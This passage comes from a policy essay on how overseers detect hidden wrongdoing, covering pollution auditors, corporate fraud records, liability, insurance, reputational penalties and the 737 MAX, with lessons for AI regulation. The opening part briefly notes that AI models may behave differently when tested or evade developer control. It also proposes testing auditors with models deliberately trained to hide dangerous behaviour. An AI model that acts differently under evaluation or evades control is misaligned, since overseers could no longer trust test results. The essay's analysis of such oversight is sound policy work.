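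Rechecking would be much harder to copy in AI audits. The colleges could judge an auditor's accuracy because pollution has agreed units, a legal limit and a standard method of measurement. No such measure exists for the chance that an AI model will evade its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. Two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions, because the result of a test depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the dangerous ability, and because a model may behave differently when tested.

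Paying auditors for accuracy could even do harm if the second opinion on an AI model is only another judgement. In Gujarat, an auditor who wanted the bonus had to predict what a college would measure, and the easiest way was to measure it honestly. An auditor who wants to match another judgement should instead guess what most experts will say. An auditor would then have a reason to keep quiet about a danger that no one else had noticed, and auditors' errors would become more alike.

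It would also be harder to catch auditors of frontier models inventing results. Duflo and colleagues found the suspicious cluster just below the limit because they had thousands of readings, and a handful of reports would be too few to show such a pattern. Researchers could count injury claims in California, but a regulator could not wait to see which auditors had been right about catastrophic risks.

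A second team could check some parts of an AI audit, such as whether the auditor tested the same model the company released, whether the company ran the tests it reported, and whether repeating those tests gives the same scores. A regulator could tie auditors' pay to accuracy on these points and keep pay for broader judgements fixed.

A tester can also create a case where the right answer is known. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Ghanem's planted software flaws work the same way. For AI, a regulator could give an auditor a model that researchers had deliberately trained to hide a dangerous behaviour. It would be fair to fail an auditor who missed the behaviour, but passing the test wouldn't guarantee that the auditor would catch dangers nobody had planted.

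## Records of who uncovers corporate fraud

Large corporate frauds leave long public records, which can show which of many routes of oversight reached a hidden problem first. An experiment can't show this, because it can test only one kind of overseer at a time. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) used these records to trace how 216 alleged frauds that took place at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. The cases include Enron and WorldCom, whose collapses led Congress to tighten the oversight of company accounts through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

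### Choosing the cases

The three economists started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders had brought against companies. They kept only suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501. Law firms sue almost automatically when a share price falls sharply, so a serious fraud at a large company is unlikely to come out without a suit. The bigger risk was including suits with no merit. The economists then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, those that settled for less than $3 million and those in which the company's managers had not started the fraud, which left 230. Finally, they removed 14 cases in which the company seemed to have paid to avoid bad publicity over events it could not have foreseen.

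The 216 cases are only allegations. Directors' insurance doesn't pay if a court finds fraud, so companies settle before a verdict and almost never admit wrongdoing. Some may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes.

The economists read about 800 news articles per case to find who had started the chain of events that exposed each fraud. A law student and at least one of the economists classified each case separately. A year later, the economists classified all the cases again without looking at the first answers. They credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with starting the Enron case. The press had called an employee, Sherron Watkins, the whistleblower, but inside information often comes out when a scandal is already under way. Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the dates the economists chose as the start of each case, so investors had apparently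 not known about the frauds before.

Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were harder to identify because they have good reasons to spread bad news and to hide that they did. The economists credited them with a case whenever bets against the company had been unusually high in the three months before the fraud came out. This raised their total from 5 cases to 22, which may be too high because some short sellers could have been acting on rumours. The total for employees is probably too low, because if an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the case would be credited to the press.

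### Who came first

Managers or directors revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The weighted shares count frauds with larger settlements and fines more heavily, and the last column shows how often the company corrected its accounts in each group's cases.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share | Weighted share | Accounts corrected |
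|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% | 62% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% | 45% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% | 43% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% | 55% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% | 60% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% | 88% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% | 100% |
| Customers and competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% | 71% |
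| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% | 40% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 20% |

These figures come from Dyck and colleagues' manuscript of September 2009. The abstract of the published article gives the same main finding without percentages. In both the table and their summary of February 2010, no group exposed more than 20% of the frauds, and the SEC and law firms together exposed 10%. The shares differ slightly from those in their 2007 version, in which employees exposed 19%, industry regulators 16% and the media 14%.

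Auditors and the SEC, whose job was to watch company accounts, together exposed 26 frauds, the same number as employees, who had no such job. Banks and stock exchanges exposed none.

Different groups also tended to find different kinds of fraud. Almost all the cases that auditors and the SEC exposed involved false accounts. Analysts and short sellers more often found companies that had misled investors in other ways. The pharmacy chain CVS, for example, allegedly promoted its plans to expand without disclosing that a shortage of pharmacists was forcing it to scale them back.

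Dyck and colleagues describe the groups as a web whose members complement one another. The table fits that description, but it would look much the same if every group could find every fraud and they differed only in who found it first. Losing one group would then only delay discovery, whereas it would leave some frauds hidden if each group finds frauds that nobody else can. A record of who came first can't distinguish these possibilities, so it is more useful to look at what happens when one group tries harder or disappears.

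Analysts, short sellers and shareholders exposed almost a third of the frauds (48 of 152). They had reason to look because the companies' shares were publicly traded, and they would have much less reason to investigate an AI developer whose shares were not. The median fraud had gone on for 1.2 years before it was exposed, and a similar delay could be far too long with a dangerous AI model.

### Cheap knowledge and strong incentives

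Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern partly by how hard it is for different groups to learn about a fraud. Employees, industry regulators and analysts come across evidence in their ordinary work. At the power company Northeast Utilities, an employee came across management misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. A short seller or securities regulator has to pick out dishonest companies from among thousands, mostly using public information.

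What people gain by speaking up also helps explain who exposes fraud. The economists compared the ten groups statistically and estimated that a financial incentive made a group 23 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. A career incentive added about 12 points, while having no inside access subtracted 15. The effect of access disappeared when the economists gave larger frauds more weight, perhaps because a big enough fraud justifies an expensive search. These estimates are rough because there were only ten groups to compare.

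Health care offers a more direct test of financial rewards. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company is defrauding the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such suits are more often possible in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 health-care frauds (41%) but only 19 of the 135 others (14%). The difference remained after the economists accounted for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's companies. But 17 cases are too few to measure the effect precisely, and health care may differ from other industries in ways the economists did not test.

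Rewards could also attract people with weak claims. Dyck and colleagues found no sign of this, since 13 of 30 health-care suits (43%) failed their tests for merit, compared with 272 of 471 (58%) in other industries. But these were shareholder suits, so the comparison doesn't show how many whistleblowers sued in the hope of a reward and had no case.

### The price of speaking up

Among employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said that their employers had dismissed them, pushed them out or changed their duties significantly. Some moved to another town to escape harassment. The engineer at Northeast Utilities later said that he would not do it again. In 37% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous.

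These people had also decided to come forward, so they presumably expected it to be worthwhile. Those who kept quiet may have had even more to lose. A few whistleblowers became rich. Three successful suits under the False Claims Act brought rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but such suits took five to ten years.

Auditors also suffered for exposing fraud. Half of those who did so lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out in another way and 5% of auditors at large companies generally. They did not clearly gain new clients as a result. Gujarat's pollution auditors faced the same conflict of interest, since their clients chose and paid them.

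Journalists who exposed fraud did better. Within a year, 3 of the 17 whose careers the economists could follow had been promoted and none had been demoted. Among 154 colleagues in similar jobs, 10% had been promoted and 12% demoted. But the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times accounted for 10 of the 11 frauds that daily newspapers exposed. These two papers have little reason to investigate a small company, and smaller papers may not be able to risk angering their advertisers.

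### What changed after the scandals

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tried to strengthen several routes at once. It banned audit firms from selling consulting work to the companies they audited, and it gave independent directors the power to hire and dismiss auditors. It also increased the SEC's budget, required companies to let employees report accounting concerns confidentially, and gave those who did stronger protection against dismissal.

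Auditors exposed 7 of 114 frauds (6%) before the Act and 9 of 38 (24%) after it. The SEC's share rose from 5% to about 10%. Dyck and colleagues can't tell whether the new rules or the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, made auditors more active. The two came at about the same time, and the collapse gave every audit firm a reason to fear missing a fraud.

The new protection for whistleblowers had no visible effect. Employees exposed 18% of the frauds (21 of 114) before it and 13% (5 of 38) after. Most of that drop came from a jump in the share that auditors exposed. Among the frauds that auditors didn't expose, employees' share fell only from 20% to 17%. Five cases are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

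Dyck and colleagues suggest several reasons legal protection might not help whistleblowers much. A law that protects an employee's job may not protect their friendships at work or their chances of promotion, and it can't save the job if the company goes bankrupt when the fraud comes out. The proposed American AI Whistleblower Protection Act would have similar limits, because a remedy for retaliation doesn't restore a career in an industry with few employers.

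### Rewards for whistleblowers

Better evidence on rewards comes from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. *Assessing the Impact of The False Claims Act on Healthcare Delivery*, a project description from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that whistleblowers have brought over 7,000 health-care suits since 1986 and that the government has recovered more than $32 billion from the suits.

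A successful whistleblower suit recovers money and can also deter other providers from billing dishonestly. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) estimated this deterrent effect for several successful suits. An earlier version of the research applied synthetic control to Medicare claims from 1999 to 2016. This method combines data on comparable spending that a suit did not affect to estimate what spending would have been without the suit. The saving is the difference between this estimate and actual spending.

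Suits that brought in $1.9 billion in settlements saved Medicare nearly $19 billion through deterrence, at little cost to the government. In a case of fraudulent spine surgery, Leder-Luis found that the changes in care after the suit modestly improved patients' health, though lower spending could be harmful if doctors became afraid to provide care that patients needed.

The ratio of ten to one applies only to successful suits. In PBS's *Whistleblowers win with False Claims Act, but does it actually deter fraud?*, David Ogden, a former Justice Department lawyer who later defended companies in such suits, makes the case against the law. He argues that most suits are dismissed or abandoned because so many have no merit. A full accounting would include what these failed suits cost companies and the government, though large savings from a few successful suits could still outweigh that cost.

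Ogden also complains that companies get too little chance to fix problems before the government becomes involved. One route can interfere with another here, because an employee who is paid only for going to the government has a reason to bypass the company's own staff, who might fix the problem sooner. Paying people who had reported the problem inside the company first would reduce this conflict.

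Such a scheme would be hard to copy for AI safety because the reward is a share of recovered money. An employee whose warning stops a dangerous release may save many lives without producing any money to share. A reward would then have to come from fines or a public fund, and somebody would have to judge how serious the danger had been.

### When a local newspaper closes

Newspaper closures test what happens when one route disappears. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examines violations at local facilities of publicly listed American companies. After a local paper closed, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, within three years according to the Rotterdam School of Management, where Peter works. The news site TribLive reports that the violations covered securities, environmental, consumer and workplace-safety law.

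Heese and colleagues examined whether local economic conditions drove the result and concluded that they did not. A failing local economy might close a newspaper and separately lead struggling companies to break more rules. The much larger rise in penalties suggests that the violations became more serious, though it could also mean that officials punished them more harshly.

These figures include only violations that came to officials' attention. If officials had relied on the newspaper for some of their leads, the true rise was larger. The regulators and courts that remained did not fully make up for the loss of the paper. Much of a local paper's value may lie in violations that managers avoid because they fear a story, and a table of who exposed what would not include those. That makes the decline of local papers more worrying. Heese and colleagues note that local papers' circulation fell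 by nearly 50% in two decades.

### How much nobody finds

All the records of exposed fraud leave out frauds that nobody discovered. They also leave out frauds that managers stopped before the public heard of them, so they understate the value of a company's own controls.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the share of fraud that goes undetected by studying the former clients of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American listed companies. Its clients had to find new auditors, who were afraid of taking on another Enron. Journalists, investors and short sellers also looked more closely at these companies.

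The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came out between then and the end of 2003. Because these frauds were already under way, the companies could not have been deterred by the extra scrutiny. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and if the scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients, then

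share of fraud normally detected = (rate of exposed fraud at other companies) ÷ (rate at former Andersen clients)

The paper's totals imply that auditors helped to expose 7 cases of fraud among the 353 former Andersen clients (2.0%) and 14 among the 2,404 others (0.58%). Dividing 0.58 by 2.0 gives 0.29, so auditors normally help to expose about 29% of the frauds of this kind.

| Kind of case | Cases in both groups | Estimated share normally detected |
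|---|---|---|
| Frauds that auditors helped to expose | 21 | 29% |
| Accounts corrected for more than clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Shareholder suits alleging fraud | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement actions over accounts or audits | 59 | 52% |

The best estimate, 33% (margin of error 24% to 45%), combines the first two measures because the new auditors were most alert to false accounts. Shareholder suits covered about 3.4% of large companies in an average year, and dividing this by 0.33 suggests that about 10% were committing fraud.

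The method would fail if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of fraud or fraud risk for the years before the scandal and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Between 2004 and 2006, when the suspicion had faded, former Andersen clients were not significantly more likely to be caught than other companies. The number of frauds detected at other companies did not catch up in those years either, so the scrutiny seems to have exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

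The scrutiny certainly did not expose every fraud, as the estimate assumes. If it exposed only 80%, the share normally detected would fall from 33% to 26%. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat their figure as an upper limit on detection. But these are alleged frauds, and if nervous auditors and opportunistic lawyers treated honest mistakes at Andersen's former clients as fraud, the method would exaggerate how much stays hidden elsewhere. The estimates have also changed since the 2014 draft, which put detection at one quarter and the share of dishonest companies at one in seven.

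Having many routes for exposing fraud is little reassurance. The United States had at least ten kinds of people and organisations exposing it, but even on a generous reading of the evidence, together they seem to have missed more than half. Ten independent routes could together catch a third of frauds even if each caught only 4%. After Andersen's collapse, the same kinds of overseers exposed about three times as many accounting frauds at its former clients because they had a strong reason to look. But they had that reason, and knew where to look, only because of a scandal in which investors had already lost their money.

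## Statistical studies of liability, insurance and market pressure

The threat of damages, lost business or more expensive insurance should make companies more careful if they expect a hidden fraud or danger to be discovered. Economists have tested this prediction with records of aircraft accidents, share prices and pollution cases. The results depend heavily on who could have prevented the harm and who suffered it.

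### A law that stopped pilots from suing

By the early 1990s, American makers of small private aircraft faced lawsuits over planes they had built decades before. Cessna and Beech had stopped making such planes, and Piper had gone bankrupt. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which barred lawsuits against manufacturers over accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old. About two-thirds of the fleet was already older than that when the law took effect.

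Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this law to study moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will bear the cost. A change in liability law usually affects both the makers and the users of a product, so researchers can't tell whose behaviour changed the number of accidents. Here, the makers had designed and sold the planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little more about their safety. If a plane became safer when its owner lost the right to sue, pilots and owners had probably become more careful.

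In their 2008 working paper of the same title, Helland and Tabarrok followed 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They compared the change in accidents among planes over 18 years old with the change among younger planes, controlling for each plane's model, year of manufacture and the ordinary effects of ageing.

| Comparison | Change in the chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Planes over 18, before and after the law, against younger planes | Down 11% |
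| Planes that turned 18 after the law had passed | Down 12% |
| Only planes aged 17 and 19 | Down about 15%, but this could be chance |
| An imaginary law passed in 1987 | Up slightly, but this could be chance |

The 11% fall is from an already low accident risk of about 0.74% per plane each year. The estimated fall would have been 19% if Helland and Tabarrok had assumed that a plane's safety changes at a steady rate as it ages, which they thought too simple. The imaginary law is a useful check because it would also have seemed to work if planes became safer at age 18 for some other reason. In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the published version, Tabarrok gives the final estimate as 13.6%.

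Pilots and owners did behave differently. Aircraft models that lost their cover flew about two-thirds fewer hours at night, when accidents are almost twice as likely to be fatal, and owners retired some old planes.

Precautions were harder to study because the records covered only planes that had crashed, and careful pilots crash less often. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at accidents that officials had blamed on the weather alone. If bad luck caused these accidents, the planes involved should be roughly typical of the fleet. In this group, pilots and owners without the right to sue had taken about 10% more of the recorded precautions, such as inspections, seat belts and flight plans.

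It is less certain that the law saved lives. Helland and Tabarrok calculated that an 11% fall would mean about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year, but this assumes that fatal accidents fell as much as the rest. When they separated minor accidents from major ones, only the minor ones clearly fell. Minor accidents made up 12% of the total, so nearly all of them would have had to disappear to explain the 11% fall, which Helland and Tabarrok found implausible. According to Tabarrok's post, the published version found a decline in both minor and major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure.

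### Who controls the danger

The aircraft study deliberately looked at planes whose design nobody could change, so it could not show whether liability makes manufacturers take more care before they sell a product, which is the main benefit of liability in Steven Shavell's model. A law that ended liability for new planes might have led to worse planes.

Liability can also make people less safe by raising prices. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the small-aircraft industry's liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which they say cut sales of new aircraft by 90%. Pilots kept flying old planes instead, and some bought home-built planes, which crash more often. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. The estimate would be too high if some of the fall in sales had other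 causes.

Liability can improve safety when it falls on someone who controls the danger. Jetson Leder-Luis studied a case of fraudulent spine surgery in which the law threatened the medical providers who decide whether to operate, and patients' health improved modestly after the lawsuit. This is a single case, and the providers were liable to the government for false bills, not to patients for their injuries. It is still consistent with the aircraft study, because lawsuits over a 30-year-old plane put the cost on a manufacturer that could no longer do much to prevent a crash, whereas the medical providers could stop performing needless operations.

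An AI developer's control over a model depends on how it releases the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, correct faults and withdraw it, so it has much more control than the maker of an old plane. It gives up most of that control if it publishes the model for anyone to download, although it could have tested the model more carefully before release.

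The aircraft result also gives only limited support to Dean Ball's proposal to protect certified AI developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Pilots who lose the right to sue still have a strong reason to avoid crashes, but ending a developer's liability does not make a fraudster who uses its AI model to rob strangers more careful.

### Investors punish fraud much more than pollution

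Companies can lose far more from a damaged reputation than from fines. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) examined all 585 cases between 1978 and 2002 in which American authorities took action over false company accounts. They measured how far each company's shares fell relative to the stock market on the days when news of the case came out. The 384 companies with enough data lost an average of 38% of their value, or $397 million.

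The three economists then divided this loss into parts. One part was a correction, because the shares had been overpriced while investors believed the false accounts. Another part reflected the fines and settlements that investors expected. They attributed the rest to lost reputation, meaning customers, suppliers and lenders would now offer the company worse terms.

| Part of the loss | Share | Average amount |
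|---|---|---|
| Correction of the false accounts | 24.5% | $97 million |
| Expected legal penalties | 8.8% | $35 million |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% | $265 million |

The reputational loss was more than seven times the legal penalties. The economists calculated it by subtracting the other two parts from the total loss, so it includes any errors in those parts. It would be too large, for example, if investors had learned other bad news about the company on the same days. But the total loss was probably larger than the economists measured, because they counted losses only on those days and only while the shares were still trading, and the worst-hit companies often dropped off the stock exchange.

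For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the truth came out. This figure covers only companies that the authorities caught. If about a third of accounting frauds are normally detected, as Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate, a company should expect to lose only about $1 beyond the correction per dollar of inflated value. Shareholders bear this loss, while the managers who commit the fraud may have sold their own shares in time.

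The result for pollution was quite different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' shares also fell, but by about as much as their legal penalties would explain. According to Mirova's summary of the paper, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the first press report of an allegation cut a company's value by 1.69% on average. Lost reputation accounted for about a fifth of that loss, a share not statistically distinguishable from zero. The losses were related to the eventual fine or damages but not to the kind of harm done.

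Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and reached the same conclusion. In newer cases, they found that share prices fell less and there was still no clear reputational penalty. Average legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the companies that paid them. If markets punish polluters mainly by anticipating the fine, this relative decline weakens both the legal and the market threat.

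### Do markets ignore harm to strangers?

One explanation for the difference is that markets punish companies for harming the people they trade with. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the pollution research, gives the example of a metal-plating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms people who fish downstream, but they don't buy metal plating, so they can't take their business elsewhere. The company's customers could, but the plating they buy is as good as before.

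Two findings support this explanation. In the study of false accounts, reputational losses were larger at companies that relied more on unwritten promises to their trading partners. Lott and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that lost reputation made up over 90% of the penalty for companies that cheated private parties they did business with.

But false accounts and pollution differ in more than who the victim is. A company that lies about its profits gives investors a reason to doubt every other figure it has published, whereas a polluter's accounts may be accurate. The studies also measured different things. The fraud study added up share losses over years of announcements about enforcement cases, while the pollution study measured the two days around the first press report. The figures of 38% and 1.69% therefore don't show that investors penalise fraud over twenty times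 as heavily as pollution. The split between legal and reputational losses is a fairer comparison, and it still clearly indicates a heavier penalty for fraud. A better test would compare cases of the same offence with different victims, such as a chemical leak that poisoned a company's customers and one that poisoned its neighbours.

If the explanation is right, market pressure should work much better for some AI risks than for others. A developer whose model leaked its customers' data or deleted their files would probably lose those customers. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would endanger the whole public, but ordinary customers might find it as useful as ever. They could leave on principle, but the pollution studies give little reason to rely on that.

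Employees may be an exception. They are also trading partners, since they sell the company their work, and Lott and colleagues mention that environmental concern could lead them to demand better terms from a polluter. AI companies compete for a few leading researchers, some of whom care a great deal about catastrophic risks, so a reckless developer might suffer more from losing staff than a metal-plating company would. No share-price study has tested this.

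### Can insurers act as regulators?

Insurance spreads the cost of accidents, but it also creates moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by inspecting their clients, requiring precautions and charging safer clients less. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can do this well enough to replace some government regulation. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they point out that regulators are not paid for performance and don't generally know more than private bodies. An insurer has its own money at stake and can learn from the claims of all its clients.

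Suppose a company has $1 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 billion accident. It could halve that chance by spending $20 million a year.

| Company's position | Yearly saving from the precaution | Would it pay $20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $5 million | No |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can check the precaution | Up to $25 million off the premium | Yes |
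| Full insurance, but the insurer can't check it | Nothing | No |

The precaution is worth $25 million a year to society, but an uninsured company can lose only the $1 billion it owns, so it ignores any harm beyond that. An insurer that would have to pay the full $5 billion has a reason to consider the whole loss. If the insurer can check whether the company has taken the precaution, insurance makes the company safer than it would be uninsured. If the insurer can't check, insurance removes even the company's weak incentive to take the precaution.

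A company would not choose to buy this policy, because the premium would be at least $50 million a year and the company itself bears only $10 million of the expected loss it covers. Someone would have to require it, as Gabriel Weil proposes for AI developers.

Some legal scholars accept that insurers limit moral hazard but doubt that they often do much more. Instead of teaching its clients to be safe, an insurer can protect itself more cheaply by raising the premium, capping the payout or excluding a danger from the policy. If it pays for research into preventing accidents, rival insurers can copy the resulting rules, and a client that has become safer can switch to one of them. An insurer also needs past claims to estimate risks, so it knows far more about house fires than about AI models that evade their developers' control.

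Insurers could regulate well in some markets even if the sceptics are right. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects examples from both sides and examines whether insurance reduces harm overall after accounting for its effect on moral hazard. Trout concludes that this depends on the circumstances, including whether companies are judgment-proof, and applies the resulting framework to frontier AI. Examples of success and failure can help identify these circumstances, but they can't show how often insurers make their clients safer. The reasoning for insurance as a regulator is sound, but this limitation makes the evidence for it weaker than the evidence on aircraft lawsuits or reputational losses.

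### When private lawsuits replace public penalties

Government agencies enforce American environmental laws, but private citizens and groups can also sue polluters under them. These suits could catch violations that officials have missed or ignored, or they could lead officials to leave enforcement to private groups.

The dirtiest plants attract both lawsuits and inspections, so counting the two is not enough to show how private lawsuits affect public enforcement. Langpap and Shimshack (2010), in *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, tried to avoid this problem by using differences between courts and judges. If some courts are friendlier to private lawsuits for reasons unrelated to local pollution, researchers can see how agencies respond when private groups sue more often. The method fails if those differences also affect agencies directly, for instance because the same judges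 hear the agencies' own cases.

Langpap and Shimshack found that private lawsuits led agencies to monitor polluters more but punish them less. The model in which overseers wait for one another to act predicts the fall in penalties but not the rise in monitoring. A lawsuit may alert an agency to a problem or embarrass it into looking more closely, and the agency may then not need to impose a penalty of its own.

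This doesn't necessarily mean that polluters faced fewer penalties overall. If ten private lawsuits each led to a penalty and the agency dropped four of its own, there would still be six more than before. The agency might also use the time it saved to pursue other polluters. *Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits* (Langpap, 2007) presents a theoretical model in which an agency with limited powers uses them fully when private lawsuits pose little threat, and relies more on the lawsuits as the expected penalty from them grows.

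Replacing a public penalty with a private one could be a loss if the public one deters more companies. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied how a fine for water pollution affects other plants by giving the regulator a reputation for toughness. A private group that wins one lawsuit may never sue again, so its victory could deter other plants less.

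Overlap also protects against an agency that is unwilling to act. The law article *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* defends this overlap, though courts and scholars commonly see duplicate lawsuits as wasteful and unfair. An average effect across many agencies can hide the benefit, because private lawsuits might add little where the agency is diligent but be the only threat where it is captured by industry.

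Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, argues that people judge a wrongdoer partly by the legal penalty it expected to face. A company that breaks a rule despite the threat of a huge fine might look more reckless than one that risked a small fine. If so, weakening the legal penalty could also reduce the damage to a company's reputation, and legal and reputational threats would be less independent than they seem.

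### Too few disasters to count

These studies need many accidents to detect an effect. Helland and Tabarrok's data include 1,778 accidents in 1993 alone. At the usual 5% significance level, researchers comparing two equally large groups of planes would need over 1,000 accidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11% fall. Even if a law halved the number of accidents, they would need about 70 in total. That is too many AI catastrophes to wait for, so researchers can't use this method to find out whether liability prevents them.

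Researchers could instead count smaller incidents, such as data leaks or failed attempts at misuse, but a policy that prevents small accidents may do little to prevent large ones. In the 2008 version of the aircraft study, only minor accidents clearly fell, and predictions of deaths based on them would probably have been too optimistic.

Incentives also change when a harm is so large that the developer is judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages). Market pressure has the same limit as liability, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Damages, lost customers and a falling share price are separate threats to a company that expects to survive, but they all reduce the value of the same company. Once one of them would be enough to destroy it, the others add almost no deterrence.

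## Investigations of the 737 MAX, Volkswagen and Three Mile Island

Some disasters are too rare to study with statistics, but official inquiries can use emails, test results and sworn testimony to trace who knew about a danger, who could have acted and when. Governments seldom open an inquiry into a danger that an engineer or inspector stopped in time, so these inquiries can show how several routes of oversight fail together but not how often they do.

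### The warnings about the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that American regulators had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted a surface on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS read only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

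On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor that MCAS was using gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. All 346 people on the two planes died.

Boeing had seen signs of this danger years earlier. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator test in November 2012 in which MCAS switched on unexpectedly. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". At least six versions of an internal Boeing document repeated this finding between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the regulator, the airlines or their pilots, and no rule required it to.

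In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful so that it would also work at low speeds. The chief project engineer who approved the change later told the committee's staff that he had not known about the 10-second test. He also had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could switch on repeatedly. He said he had depended on the advice of the engineers, none of whom reported to him.

Some Boeing employees had a duty to review the design on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer approve parts of an aircraft because they know the design well and the agency has too few specialists. At least four of these reviewers knew about the 10-second test. In 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a reviewer raised concerns about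 false sensor readings, but Boeing colleagues discounted those concerns. The committee found no evidence that any of this information reached the FAA.

The reviewers formally answered to the FAA but worked for Boeing, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors depended on the factories they inspected. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the reviewers who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

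Boeing had a large financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on this contract alone. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A delegated reviewer agreed to the plan.

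Hindsight makes some of these warnings look clearer than they were. The committee already knew which system had failed when it searched about 600,000 pages of records. A fair test would also count the concerns engineers raised about parts that never caused an accident, but nobody has done this. When one engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue, a colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot who kept fighting the system could end up with the plane badly out of balance. That was a serious misjudgement, but possibly an honest one. The 10-second test is harder to excuse, because Boeing described the outcome as potentially catastrophic in its own documents before anyone had died.

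Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's harshest judgements, such as its claim that Boeing had a "culture of concealment", therefore deserve some caution, but other inquiries support its account of how little the regulator understood.

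### Why the regulator did not see the whole system

The FAA's flight-test staff knew that Boeing had made MCAS stronger, but key certification engineers did not, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020), an account of an inquiry by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. A few hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger version, the company asked other FAA officials to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Those officials agreed without knowing about the change. As a result, most pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

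The FAA also relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes from earlier models, according to the inspector general's finding quoted in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. Boeing did not identify MCAS as a significant change, so the FAA did not focus on it.

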